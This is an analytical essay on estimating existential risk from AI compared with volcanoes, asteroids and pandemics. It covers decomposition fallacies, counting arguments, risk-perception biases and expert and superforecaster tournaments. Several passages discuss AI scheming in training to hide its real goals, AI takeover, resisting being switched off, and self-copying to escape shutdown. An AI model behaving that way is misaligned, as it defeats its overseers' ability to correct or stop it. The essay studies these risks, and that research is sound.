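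*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing routes can mislead people just as listing steps can. If someone is reluctant to give any route a probability below 3%, listing 20 routes raises the total to 46%. The routes may also overlap. If all five routes in the first example depended on the same 3% event, such as the loss of one crucial safeguard, the total would be 3%, not 14%.

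### Why the steps are still useful

Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that doctors can one day revive them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought they were much less likely. He also denied aiming for a low answer. Friends had almost convinced him that cryonics would work, and he became much more doubtful only after estimating the steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he accepted that people can misuse the method but wanted to see more cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

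Kaufman's critics still had a point that an unlikely success at one step should change the estimates for later steps. One commenter noted that Kaufman gave people only about a 3% chance of being frozen successfully and staying frozen. If that did happen, cryonics would probably have become popular and well funded, which would also improve the chance of revival. Adjusting some 30 later estimates for this is very difficult. In defence of breaking questions into steps, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest, recalled that its best forecasters did so all the time.

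The name "fallacy" is therefore too strong. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put in. A forecaster who skips the steps and guesses an overall probability of 5% has to make the same judgements without showing them. Carlsmith warns that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must go wrong for its conclusion to be true.

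Breaking an argument into steps also makes disagreements easier to locate. Carlsmith gives his lowest probabilities to the claims that safe systems will be difficult to build and that people will fail to stop dangerous ones in time. Thorstad notes that critics can attack different premises. Some doubt that developers could build such powerful systems by 2070, and others doubt that losing control would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself objects to the claims about power-seeking.

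*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim by experiment, which they can't do with a bare estimate of 5%.

### Splitting a supervolcano

Natural catastrophes also involve more than one step. For a supervolcano to wipe out humanity, a huge eruption must occur and its effects must then kill people in every part of the world. The first row below uses the newer estimate of one supereruption every 17,000 years. The other figures are placeholders.

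| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A supereruption occurs this century | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| It cools the whole planet severely | 50% | 0.29% |
| Harvests fail worldwide for several years | 50% | 0.15% |
| Stored food and substitutes run out almost everywhere | 50% | 0.073% |
| Fishing communities and remote tribes also starve | 50% | 0.037% |
| The last scattered survivors die out | 50% | 0.018% |

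Suppose a sceptic splits an AI catastrophe into six steps, gives each a 40% chance and gets 0.41%. If the risk from supervolcanoes is also split into six steps that end in extinction, AI comes out 22 times as dangerous. The sceptic would wrongly conclude that volcanoes are more dangerous if they compared the 0.41% with 0.59%, which is only the chance of an eruption. Someone worried about AI could make the opposite mistake by comparing a single guess of 10% for AI with the 0.018% at the bottom of the table.

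The placeholders have the same weakness as the numbers for AI. Combining the table's last five steps into one with a 50% chance would raise the total sixteenfold, to 0.29%. In this case the historical record can expose the error. Humanity has lived through about 12 eruptions of this size. If each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all 12 would have been about 1 in 4,000. The five separate steps imply a 3% chance per eruption, which would have made the chance of surviving all 12 68%. Carlsmith's later premises have no such check, so a forecaster who splits them too finely or too coarsely is less likely to find out.

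### Arguments that are easy to tell

An argument can be simple to state and still need many things to be true. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares state their case in six words in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case depends on claims about what goals an AI would acquire, whether it would act on them, how powerful it would be and whether anyone could stop it. A forecast also depends on whether anyone will build such a system, which the title leaves open.

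*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for offering an extended metaphor without clear premises. The book's critics say this makes its argument hard to answer, because a reader cannot tell which claim to check. That is a good reason not to give the argument extra credit for being simple, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. Setting out the premises, as Carlsmith did, could answer the objection.

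Stories with more detail can mislead in a different way. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Consider two predictions:

- A pandemic will kill a billion people by 2100.
- A virus will escape from a secret military laboratory, officials will cover it up, and the resulting pandemic will kill a billion people by 2100.

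The prediction that a catastrophic pandemic will occur and begin in a particular way can seem more believable than the prediction that one will occur at all, because it explains how the disaster starts. But whenever the specific prediction comes true, so does the general one, so the specific one can't be more likely. If the general prediction has a 5% chance of coming true and a fifth of such pandemics would begin in that way, the specific prediction has a 1% chance.

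A person who describes exactly how an AI would take over may make a takeover feel more likely, even though that specific scenario is less likely than a takeover in general. The details are still useful evidence that a takeover is possible. If they reveal a route the listener had wrongly ruled out, they should raise the listener's estimate of the probability of a takeover. But that estimate must cover all routes, and the one described may account for only a small part of it.

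Reassuring arguments can be just as easy to state, such as "We could always switch it off." For that to work, people have to notice the danger in time, agree that it is serious, be able to reach every copy of the system and be willing to lose whatever the system does for them. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones are met, the chance of meeting all four is 41%. A defender of the off switch can fairly reply that people have other ways to regain control, just as Carlsmith can say that there are other routes to disaster.

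### A constant risk or a special century

Many people who expect a dangerous century also think the danger will pass. They believe humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Thorstad objects that people who put great value on reducing existential risk rely on this belief without good evidence.

His objection is easiest to see in the expected number of further centuries humanity will survive. If the risk is *r* this century and *q* in each later one, that number is (1 − *r*)/*q*.

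| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Centuries survived on average | Average if this century were completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 800 | 1,000 |

With a constant risk, making this century completely safe gains only one century on average, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. If the risk stayed high, a later catastrophe would soon destroy whatever people saved now. The gain becomes enormous only in the last row, where the risk falls sharply after this century. According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the hypothesis requires a dangerous period of fewer than 50 centuries, followed by a risk of less than 1% per century. He examines three arguments for expecting such a fall and finds none convincing.

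A constant rate of extinction risk fits human history only if it is very low. At 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would be one in a number with 194 digits. Simplicity could still give a constant rate the higher prior, because it takes one number to describe, while a rate that rises and then falls takes several. But anyone who prefers a constant rate has to deny that new weapons have raised it.

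The claim that the total risk has not changed is not simple. Before 1945 nobody could die in a nuclear war. For the total risk to have stayed the same since then, either nuclear weapons must add nothing to it or some other danger must have fallen by exactly the same amount. A better rule is that the total risk depends on which causes exist and how dangerous each one is. This rule stays the same even though the total changes whenever people invent or remove a cause.

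This reply shows only that the risk can change. To show that AI has raised it by a large amount, people still need evidence about AI.

Thorstad mainly criticises the second half of the hypothesis, the fall in risk. Whether AI is more dangerous than asteroids this century depends only on the first half. Someone could accept everything he says about the distant future and still consider AI far more dangerous than any natural hazard until 2100. Accepting his criticism would, however, change their estimate of the value of preventing the catastrophe.

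In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad on the second half. He agrees that dealing with risks one by one would not be enough and that humanity would need a much bigger change, such as settling other planets. Settlements would protect people best from disasters confined to one planet. If three planets each had an independent 20% chance of disaster in a century, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%. An asteroid can hit only one of them, but a hostile AI could send copies of itself to the others. Space settlement is therefore a better reason to expect a fall in natural risk than in AI risk.

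### Counting possible goals

Some people argue that AI is likely to be dangerous because only a tiny share of all possible goals are compatible with human survival. Turner's theorem, which Thorstad criticised for treating an AI as a random draw from every shuffle of its values, is a related mathematical result. Carlsmith used a version of the argument in a later report about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims so it can pursue others later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so there are "more" possible schemers and training might be expected to produce one.

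Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. They consider a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, trained to add four-digit numbers on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer all 100 million questions while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways get nearly every other answer wrong. By the same counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on new ones, but it learned to add.

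Other researchers showed that bad networks exist by deliberately training some to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks got nearly every training example right but scored less than 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training avoids the bad solutions even though there are many of them, so their number is a poor guide to how often it will find one.

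Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how people divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic geometry puzzle. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge. The puzzle is to find how likely a random straight line drawn across the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

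| What is chosen at random | Chance that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| The two points where it meets the circle | 1/3 |
| Its distance from the centre, along a radius | 1/2 |
| Its midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely, and thinking about the circle can't show which method is right. To choose between them, we need to know how the line is drawn. Similarly, for AI, we need to know how training selects goals.

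Several readers of the Belrose and Pope essay thought it counted the wrong things. Training adjusts the settings inside a network, and a simple rule can correspond to many more settings than a complicated one. Suppose a program has to fill 20 bits. If a rule needs 12, the other 8 can take any value, so 256 programs follow that rule. A rule that needs 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 programs follow it. A program picked at random is therefore 64 times as likely to follow the simpler rule, which is the same ratio that Solomonoff's prior gives. Counting this way correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

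This makes counting defensible as a method, but it does not show that most trained systems will be dangerous. It could support either side, because the simplest goal that fits the training may or may not be the one people want. In one experiment, an AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. It learned the wrong goal, going right, which is simpler than looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training games, the AI learned to look for it.

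Scheming may be harder to correct than a wrong rule for addition. One reader argued that a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its real goal, so good performance would not reveal that goal. This is a serious objection to comparing the two, because a network with the wrong rule for addition visibly fails on new sums. But the reader assumed a system that could already plan and deceive, and conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty. Belrose and Pope also think that networks favour behaviour that changes gradually, while a schemer has to change suddenly when it sees a chance to escape.

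They put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument doesn't support a number that low, because refuting a reason to expect scheming is not evidence that scheming is rare. Carlsmith told them that he relied more on a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves some weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admitted that this was not especially principled. It is a reasonable basis for investigating the danger but a poor one for estimating its size.

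Suppose one in a million of the goals an AI could have is safe. If training is equally likely to produce any goal, the AI is almost certain to be dangerous. If training makes the safe goal a million times as likely as each of the others, the chance of safety is 50%, and at a billion times it is 99.9%. The share of goals that are safe matters much less than how strongly training favours them, which nobody has measured for superhuman AI. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar point about animals. Hardly any of the possible strings of DNA that would produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs.

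The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives a count less weight the further it is from how developers train AI. One commenter added that human-friendly goals take up a small share of almost any list of goals. This is a fair reason not to assume that safety will come without effort. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, concludes more generally that nobody can show AI will seek power in a harmful way without making substantive assumptions about its goals and how it acquires them.

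Counting possibilities can also make a risk look small. A very capable machine might do many things, such as proving theorems or designing bridges, and only a tiny share of them involve killing anyone. Concluding from this that the machine is safe would be the same mistake.

### A fair rule for both sides

Simplicity is a fair reason to prefer one hypothesis over another when both explain the same evidence but one needs an extra assumption that the evidence does not support. A ranking of risks has to apply the same standard to every risk. Each estimate should give the probability of the same outcome, include all the main routes to it and use conditional probabilities for the steps along each route. If an analyst divides one risk into six steps, the others need a similar level of detail.

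Swapping the names of the risks is a quick way to find arguments that hold them to different standards. "An AI catastrophe is unlikely because it needs many steps" becomes "a volcanic extinction is unlikely because it needs many steps", which is true to the same limited extent. "Most possible goals are dangerous" becomes "most possible orbits miss the Earth", but astronomers measure the orbits of actual asteroids rather than relying on that generalisation.

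Analysts can also test whether the number of steps affected the answer by estimating the same risk with fewer steps. Carlsmith did this with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep the two consistent. A stronger test would give the long version to one group of forecasters and the short version to another.

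## How memory, vividness and blame distort the comparison

People can hold every risk to the same standard and still misjudge how likely each one is. They rarely have statistics to hand, so they rely partly on what they can remember or imagine. They also tend to react more strongly to harm when somebody is to blame.

### Judging by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the mental shortcut of estimating how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973, *Availability*). This often works because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when an event is memorable for some other reason.

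In one of their tests, 152 people said whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in the third. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "ask".

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely a seemingly unique event is by inventing a story that leads to it. If no plausible story comes to mind, they treat the event as practically impossible. A compelling story makes the event seem likely, but can also stop them from thinking of other ways it could happen. Someone who pictures an army of killer robots may overlook a slow loss of control over AI.

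Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people in a conflict imagine their own moves more easily than their opponents', like a chess player who finds new possibilities after switching sides. Someone who expects to switch off a hostile AI may be making this mistake if they picture it doing nothing to stop them.

### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues compared people's impressions with American death statistics. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair killed more people, and how many times more.

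The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. They usually got the order right if one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they were much worse at judging the size of the difference. The typical student was wrong by a factor of 22.5, and the typical League member by a factor of 17.6. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only about one person in five in each group thought strokes killed more.

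In another experiment, the researchers told participants that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the other figures. The table gives the average estimates of 39 people, calculated as geometric means to limit the effect of a few huge guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
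| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People overestimated most of the rare causes of death and underestimated the common ones. They thought smallpox still killed Americans, although it had killed nobody in the country since 1949. If people make the same error with global catastrophes, they will overestimate very unlikely ones, such as extinction by asteroid, and the risks from AI and asteroids will seem closer in likelihood than they are. But this extrapolates from causes that mostly kill people every year.

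Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones, partly because of news coverage. The local newspaper reported almost ten times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common.

This became one of the best-known findings about risk, but it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared the American data with later studies of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media gave dramatic causes too much attention in all three countries, but people's own estimates showed the same pattern only in the American data. The combined results were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's errors as if it did. The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates much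 better than media coverage did.

Pachur's results weaken the common claim that people think a danger is frequent because they see it on the news. They do not settle whether this is true of AI, because nobody knows anyone who died in an AI takeover and people therefore cannot check media coverage against their own experience. Coverage could also make people more worried about a danger without changing how often they think it happens.

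### AI, asteroids and pandemics

An AI catastrophe may seem impossible because nobody remembers one, or likely because films, news and warnings have made it easy to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers would have felt that accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about it. In an experiment reported in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, people who imagined the bad consequences of risky activities gave those activities higher risk ratings than people who did arithmetic instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI as if it were a person could make speculative dangers more vivid, but calls for more research on whether it does.

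These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger for AI. Knowing that people rely on availability therefore does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI or from other threats.

| Threat | Possible reason for underestimating it | Possible reason for overestimating it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Nobody remembers one | Films, news and detailed warnings |
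| Large asteroid impact | Nobody remembers one | Disaster films and the death of the dinosaurs |
| Severe pandemic, as people saw it before COVID-19 | Hardly anyone alive remembered the 1918 influenza | Films about outbreaks |
| Pandemic far worse than COVID-19, as people see it now | COVID-19 seems like the worst case | Fresh memories of COVID-19 |

For asteroids, the measured impact rate shows whether an estimate is too high or too low. Asteroids three kilometres across hit Earth only about once every 10 million years, so an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for such an impact this century is about a hundred times too high.

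Memories of COVID-19 may lead people to overestimate the chance of a similar pandemic while underestimating the chance of a much worse one. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. In a 2008 survey of biases in judging global risks, Yudkowsky warned that societies may make the same mistake and prepare only for disasters of a familiar size.

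But a higher estimate after COVID-19 is not necessarily biased. Suppose that in 2019 someone thought the yearly chance of such a pandemic was either 0.1% or 2.5%, with both equally likely. When a pandemic began the next year, they should have raised their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 96%. Someone who was already sure of 2.5% had no reason to change their estimate. To call an increase biased, a critic has to know what the person believed before and what they learned.

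Vivid stories can also help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants thought of into 17 types. Among people who had no story, almost four fifths of the answers concerned damage to health, loss of services or privacy. People who read and discussed a story also thought of cultural and political harms. Their answers were as varied as if spread evenly over about 13 types, compared with five for people who had no story. The experiment did not test how likely these harms were.

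### Dread and blame

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied the qualities that make a technology seem risky, such as whether people choose to face the danger and whether they dread it. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) contrasts this approach with mathematical models that focus on possible outcomes and their probabilities.

In later work, Slovic grouped most of these qualities into two dimensions. The first, dread, is strongest for dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. The second, unfamiliarity, is greatest for dangers that seem new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Students and League members rated it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, although they thought it killed very few people in an ordinary year. They worried about a disaster, which could happen even if few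 people had died so far.

AI is also new and poorly understood, and many people doubt that anyone could control a very powerful system. This may explain why AI frightens them, but their fear does not show how likely a catastrophe is. These qualities can still be relevant evidence, because a new technology has only a short safety record.

Blame also affects people's judgements. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments in which people judged the same damage, such as a given number of dead birds, to be worse when humans caused it than when nature did. The feelings the event aroused accounted for the whole difference. People also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power after reading identical information about risks.

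In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) gave 185 people, mostly students, ten pairs of equally severe harms, each with one natural and one artificial cause. They asked about severity and likelihood separately. More people judged the artificial version more dangerous in nine pairs and worse in seven, but more likely in only five. In four pairs, more people judged the natural version more likely.

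| Question | Carbon monoxide poisoning | No difference | Heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more dangerous? | 144 | 28 | 10 |
| Which is worse? | 124 | 42 | 16 |
| Which is more likely? | 38 | 42 | 101 |

Most people thought the poisoning was worse, and most thought the heatwave was more likely. There is no contradiction in believing both.

When Rudski and colleagues asked another 91 people about blame, more of them felt outrage at the artificial version in seven of the ten pairs. But some pairs differed in more than their cause. One compared a dog bite with a stabbing, and people may reasonably fear that someone who has stabbed them will do it again.

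Blame may reduce people's concern for victims. *Donating to disaster victims*, by Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, reports two studies, with 76 and 219 participants. According to The Psychologist, people were less willing to give money after human-caused disasters, and in the larger study this seemed to be because they thought the victims were more to blame. That study compared the 2004 Asian tsunami with the war in Darfur, which differed in many ways besides their cause.

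Attitudes to nature may also matter. Siegrist and Berthold (2024) surveyed 531 people in Germany for *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*. Those who saw nature as benevolent tended to see greater risks in things like pesticides and food additives. The link with natural dangers such as lightning was weaker. This is a correlation, and it does not show whose view of the risks was more accurate.

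Caring more about deaths that somebody caused is a moral judgement, and possibly a reasonable one. If an asteroid and an AI system would each kill a billion people, someone could be angrier about the AI because its developers chose to build it. The error is to treat that anger as evidence that the AI catastrophe is more likely.

The cause of a disaster can affect the probability of another. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, that would be strong evidence that laboratory accidents can start pandemics, but it would not change how many people the disease had killed.

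### What people mean when they worry about AI

Polls that ask which threats worry people most combine judgements about likelihood, severity and blame. Someone may worry more about AI than about a pandemic because they think it is more likely, because they think it would be worse or because they are angry with technology companies. The size of a catastrophe may also have little effect on worry. Yudkowsky's survey cites a study in which people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If concern about human deaths grows as slowly with their number, a poll about worry will hardly distinguish a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity from extinction.

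*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) avoids part of this problem. In its survey, 400 American voters and 120 AI experts gave separate ratings for the likelihood and the impact of 18 AI risks. But because the survey covers only AI, it cannot show how people rank AI risks against asteroids or nuclear war.

A poll that lists AI beside nuclear war compares a technology with an event, and respondents who choose AI may be thinking about their jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public becomes more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about employment, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. A high ranking for "AI" is therefore poor evidence that people expect it to kill everyone. A fair poll would ask how likely each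 threat is to cause the same outcome, such as the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100.

In three online experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that warnings about extinction from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. Some critics worry that such warnings make people care less about present harms. The experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, had more than 10,000 participants from the US and the UK, according to the Zurich research programme DIZH.

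This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that this evidence does not settle whether the warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by attracting hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues think it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

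### Using bias in place of an argument

Both sides can use this research to dismiss their opponents. Sceptics can say that worried people have watched too many films, and worried people can say that sceptics cannot imagine a disaster that has never happened. Either side may be right about the other's psychology, but neither claim answers the other side's arguments. Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorem would be just as strong, and Apollo Research's tests of the o3 model just as informative, whatever the researchers found easy to imagine.

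Yudkowsky's survey ends by warning that any unwelcome idea will seem to fit some known bias. He advises critics to begin with their opponent's factual errors, because if there are none, the opponent's psychology hardly matters.

Knowing about a bias does not protect people from it. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked a new group of students to improve on some badly wrong answers from the team's first experiment. Some of the students also read an explanation of how memory and publicity cause such errors. On average, 54% of those who read it moved closer to the truth, compared with 52% of those who did not.

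To show that vividness has biased an estimate, researchers have to change how vivid the information is without changing the evidence. They could give two groups the same facts and arguments about AI, once as a dramatic story and once as a plain list. If the group that read the story gave higher probabilities, the drama would be the likely reason.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar experiment, which randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. The texts included a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a news article that did not mention extinction. Random assignment can show whether a text changes experts' minds. But these texts also contain different arguments, so an expert who changed their mind might have been persuaded by a good argument rather than by vividness.

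Even a proven bias justifies only a limited correction. If a dramatic story raised the average estimate of AI risk from 2% to 4%, researchers would know that the drama had added two percentage points. The true risk could still be 0.1% or 10%, and they would need evidence about AI itself to tell which figure was closer.

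## Why experts and superforecasters disagree about AI

Researchers can try to avoid these distortions by asking people who have studied the dangers or who have a record of accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same questions, and they disagreed most about AI.

The project began partly because Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to see whether other people would give figures similar to those in Ord's table. Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that many people cited Ord's figures although they were one philosopher's judgement.

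### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and 89 were superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting contest funded by an American intelligence agency. Such contests ask about things like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead.

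The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each contained both kinds of people.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A bonus paid in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Each participant predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and closer predictions earned better scores.

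Rewarding people for predicting a group's opinion is useful only if the group is right. Karger's team tested this method on short-range questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid for correctly predicting what superforecasters would say were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. The method therefore works when superforecasters are a good guide, but people dispute whether they are a good guide to AI risk.

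### What each group predicted

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the superforecasters with about 30 AI experts. These are the medians.

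| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI figures are easy to confuse with the totals. In the interview, Karger once gave the totals, 6% and 1%, as the chances of extinction by AI.

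The two groups' estimates differ by a smaller factor for the distant future than for the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects of advanced AI than about when it would arrive. The experts expected it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. Both groups also thought that by 2050 an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers. But the experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance.

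After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the groups disagreed mainly about when AGI will arrive, this assumption should have brought their estimates close together. But the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times before. The comparison is slightly inexact because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause.

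### Four months of argument

The gap between the two groups narrowed during the debate but did not close. Before it began, the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from 12 times. It narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate, as the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original view.

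Karger is not sure that persuasion explains even the experts' change. News about work on AI safety may have reassured them during those months, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. The quality of the debate also varied. In one exchange Karger described, an expert relied on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that Ord was just one philosopher, and they got no further. Some participants later blamed the format. One said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning.

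Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This bias could affect long-range forecasts more, because someone who is wrong about 2100 probably won't face the embarrassment that soon follows a wrong forecast about next year. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to arrive late in the century would forecast the same way.

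### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single topic. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

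The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the debate, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the debate had not caused their changes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement.

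The participants also looked for "cruxes", short-range questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance. Without it, their estimate should fall to about 0.09%.

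For the median pair of participants, even one of the best cruxes (questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement) would be expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. The institute points out that if a single question could settle the matter, people who knew about it would already disagree less. Participants considered the questions one at a time, so several surprising answers in the same direction could still change their minds substantially.

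The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including extinction, the loss of at least half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

Karger takes this to mean that they disagree mainly about when the danger will come. Their other answers support him. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

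Timing may not fully explain the disagreement. The thousand-year question covered a different outcome as well as a longer period, so the sceptics' 30% is not directly comparable with the worried group's 20%. If the 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must either expect most of the danger after 2100 or think that AI is much more likely to make life terrible than to end civilisation.

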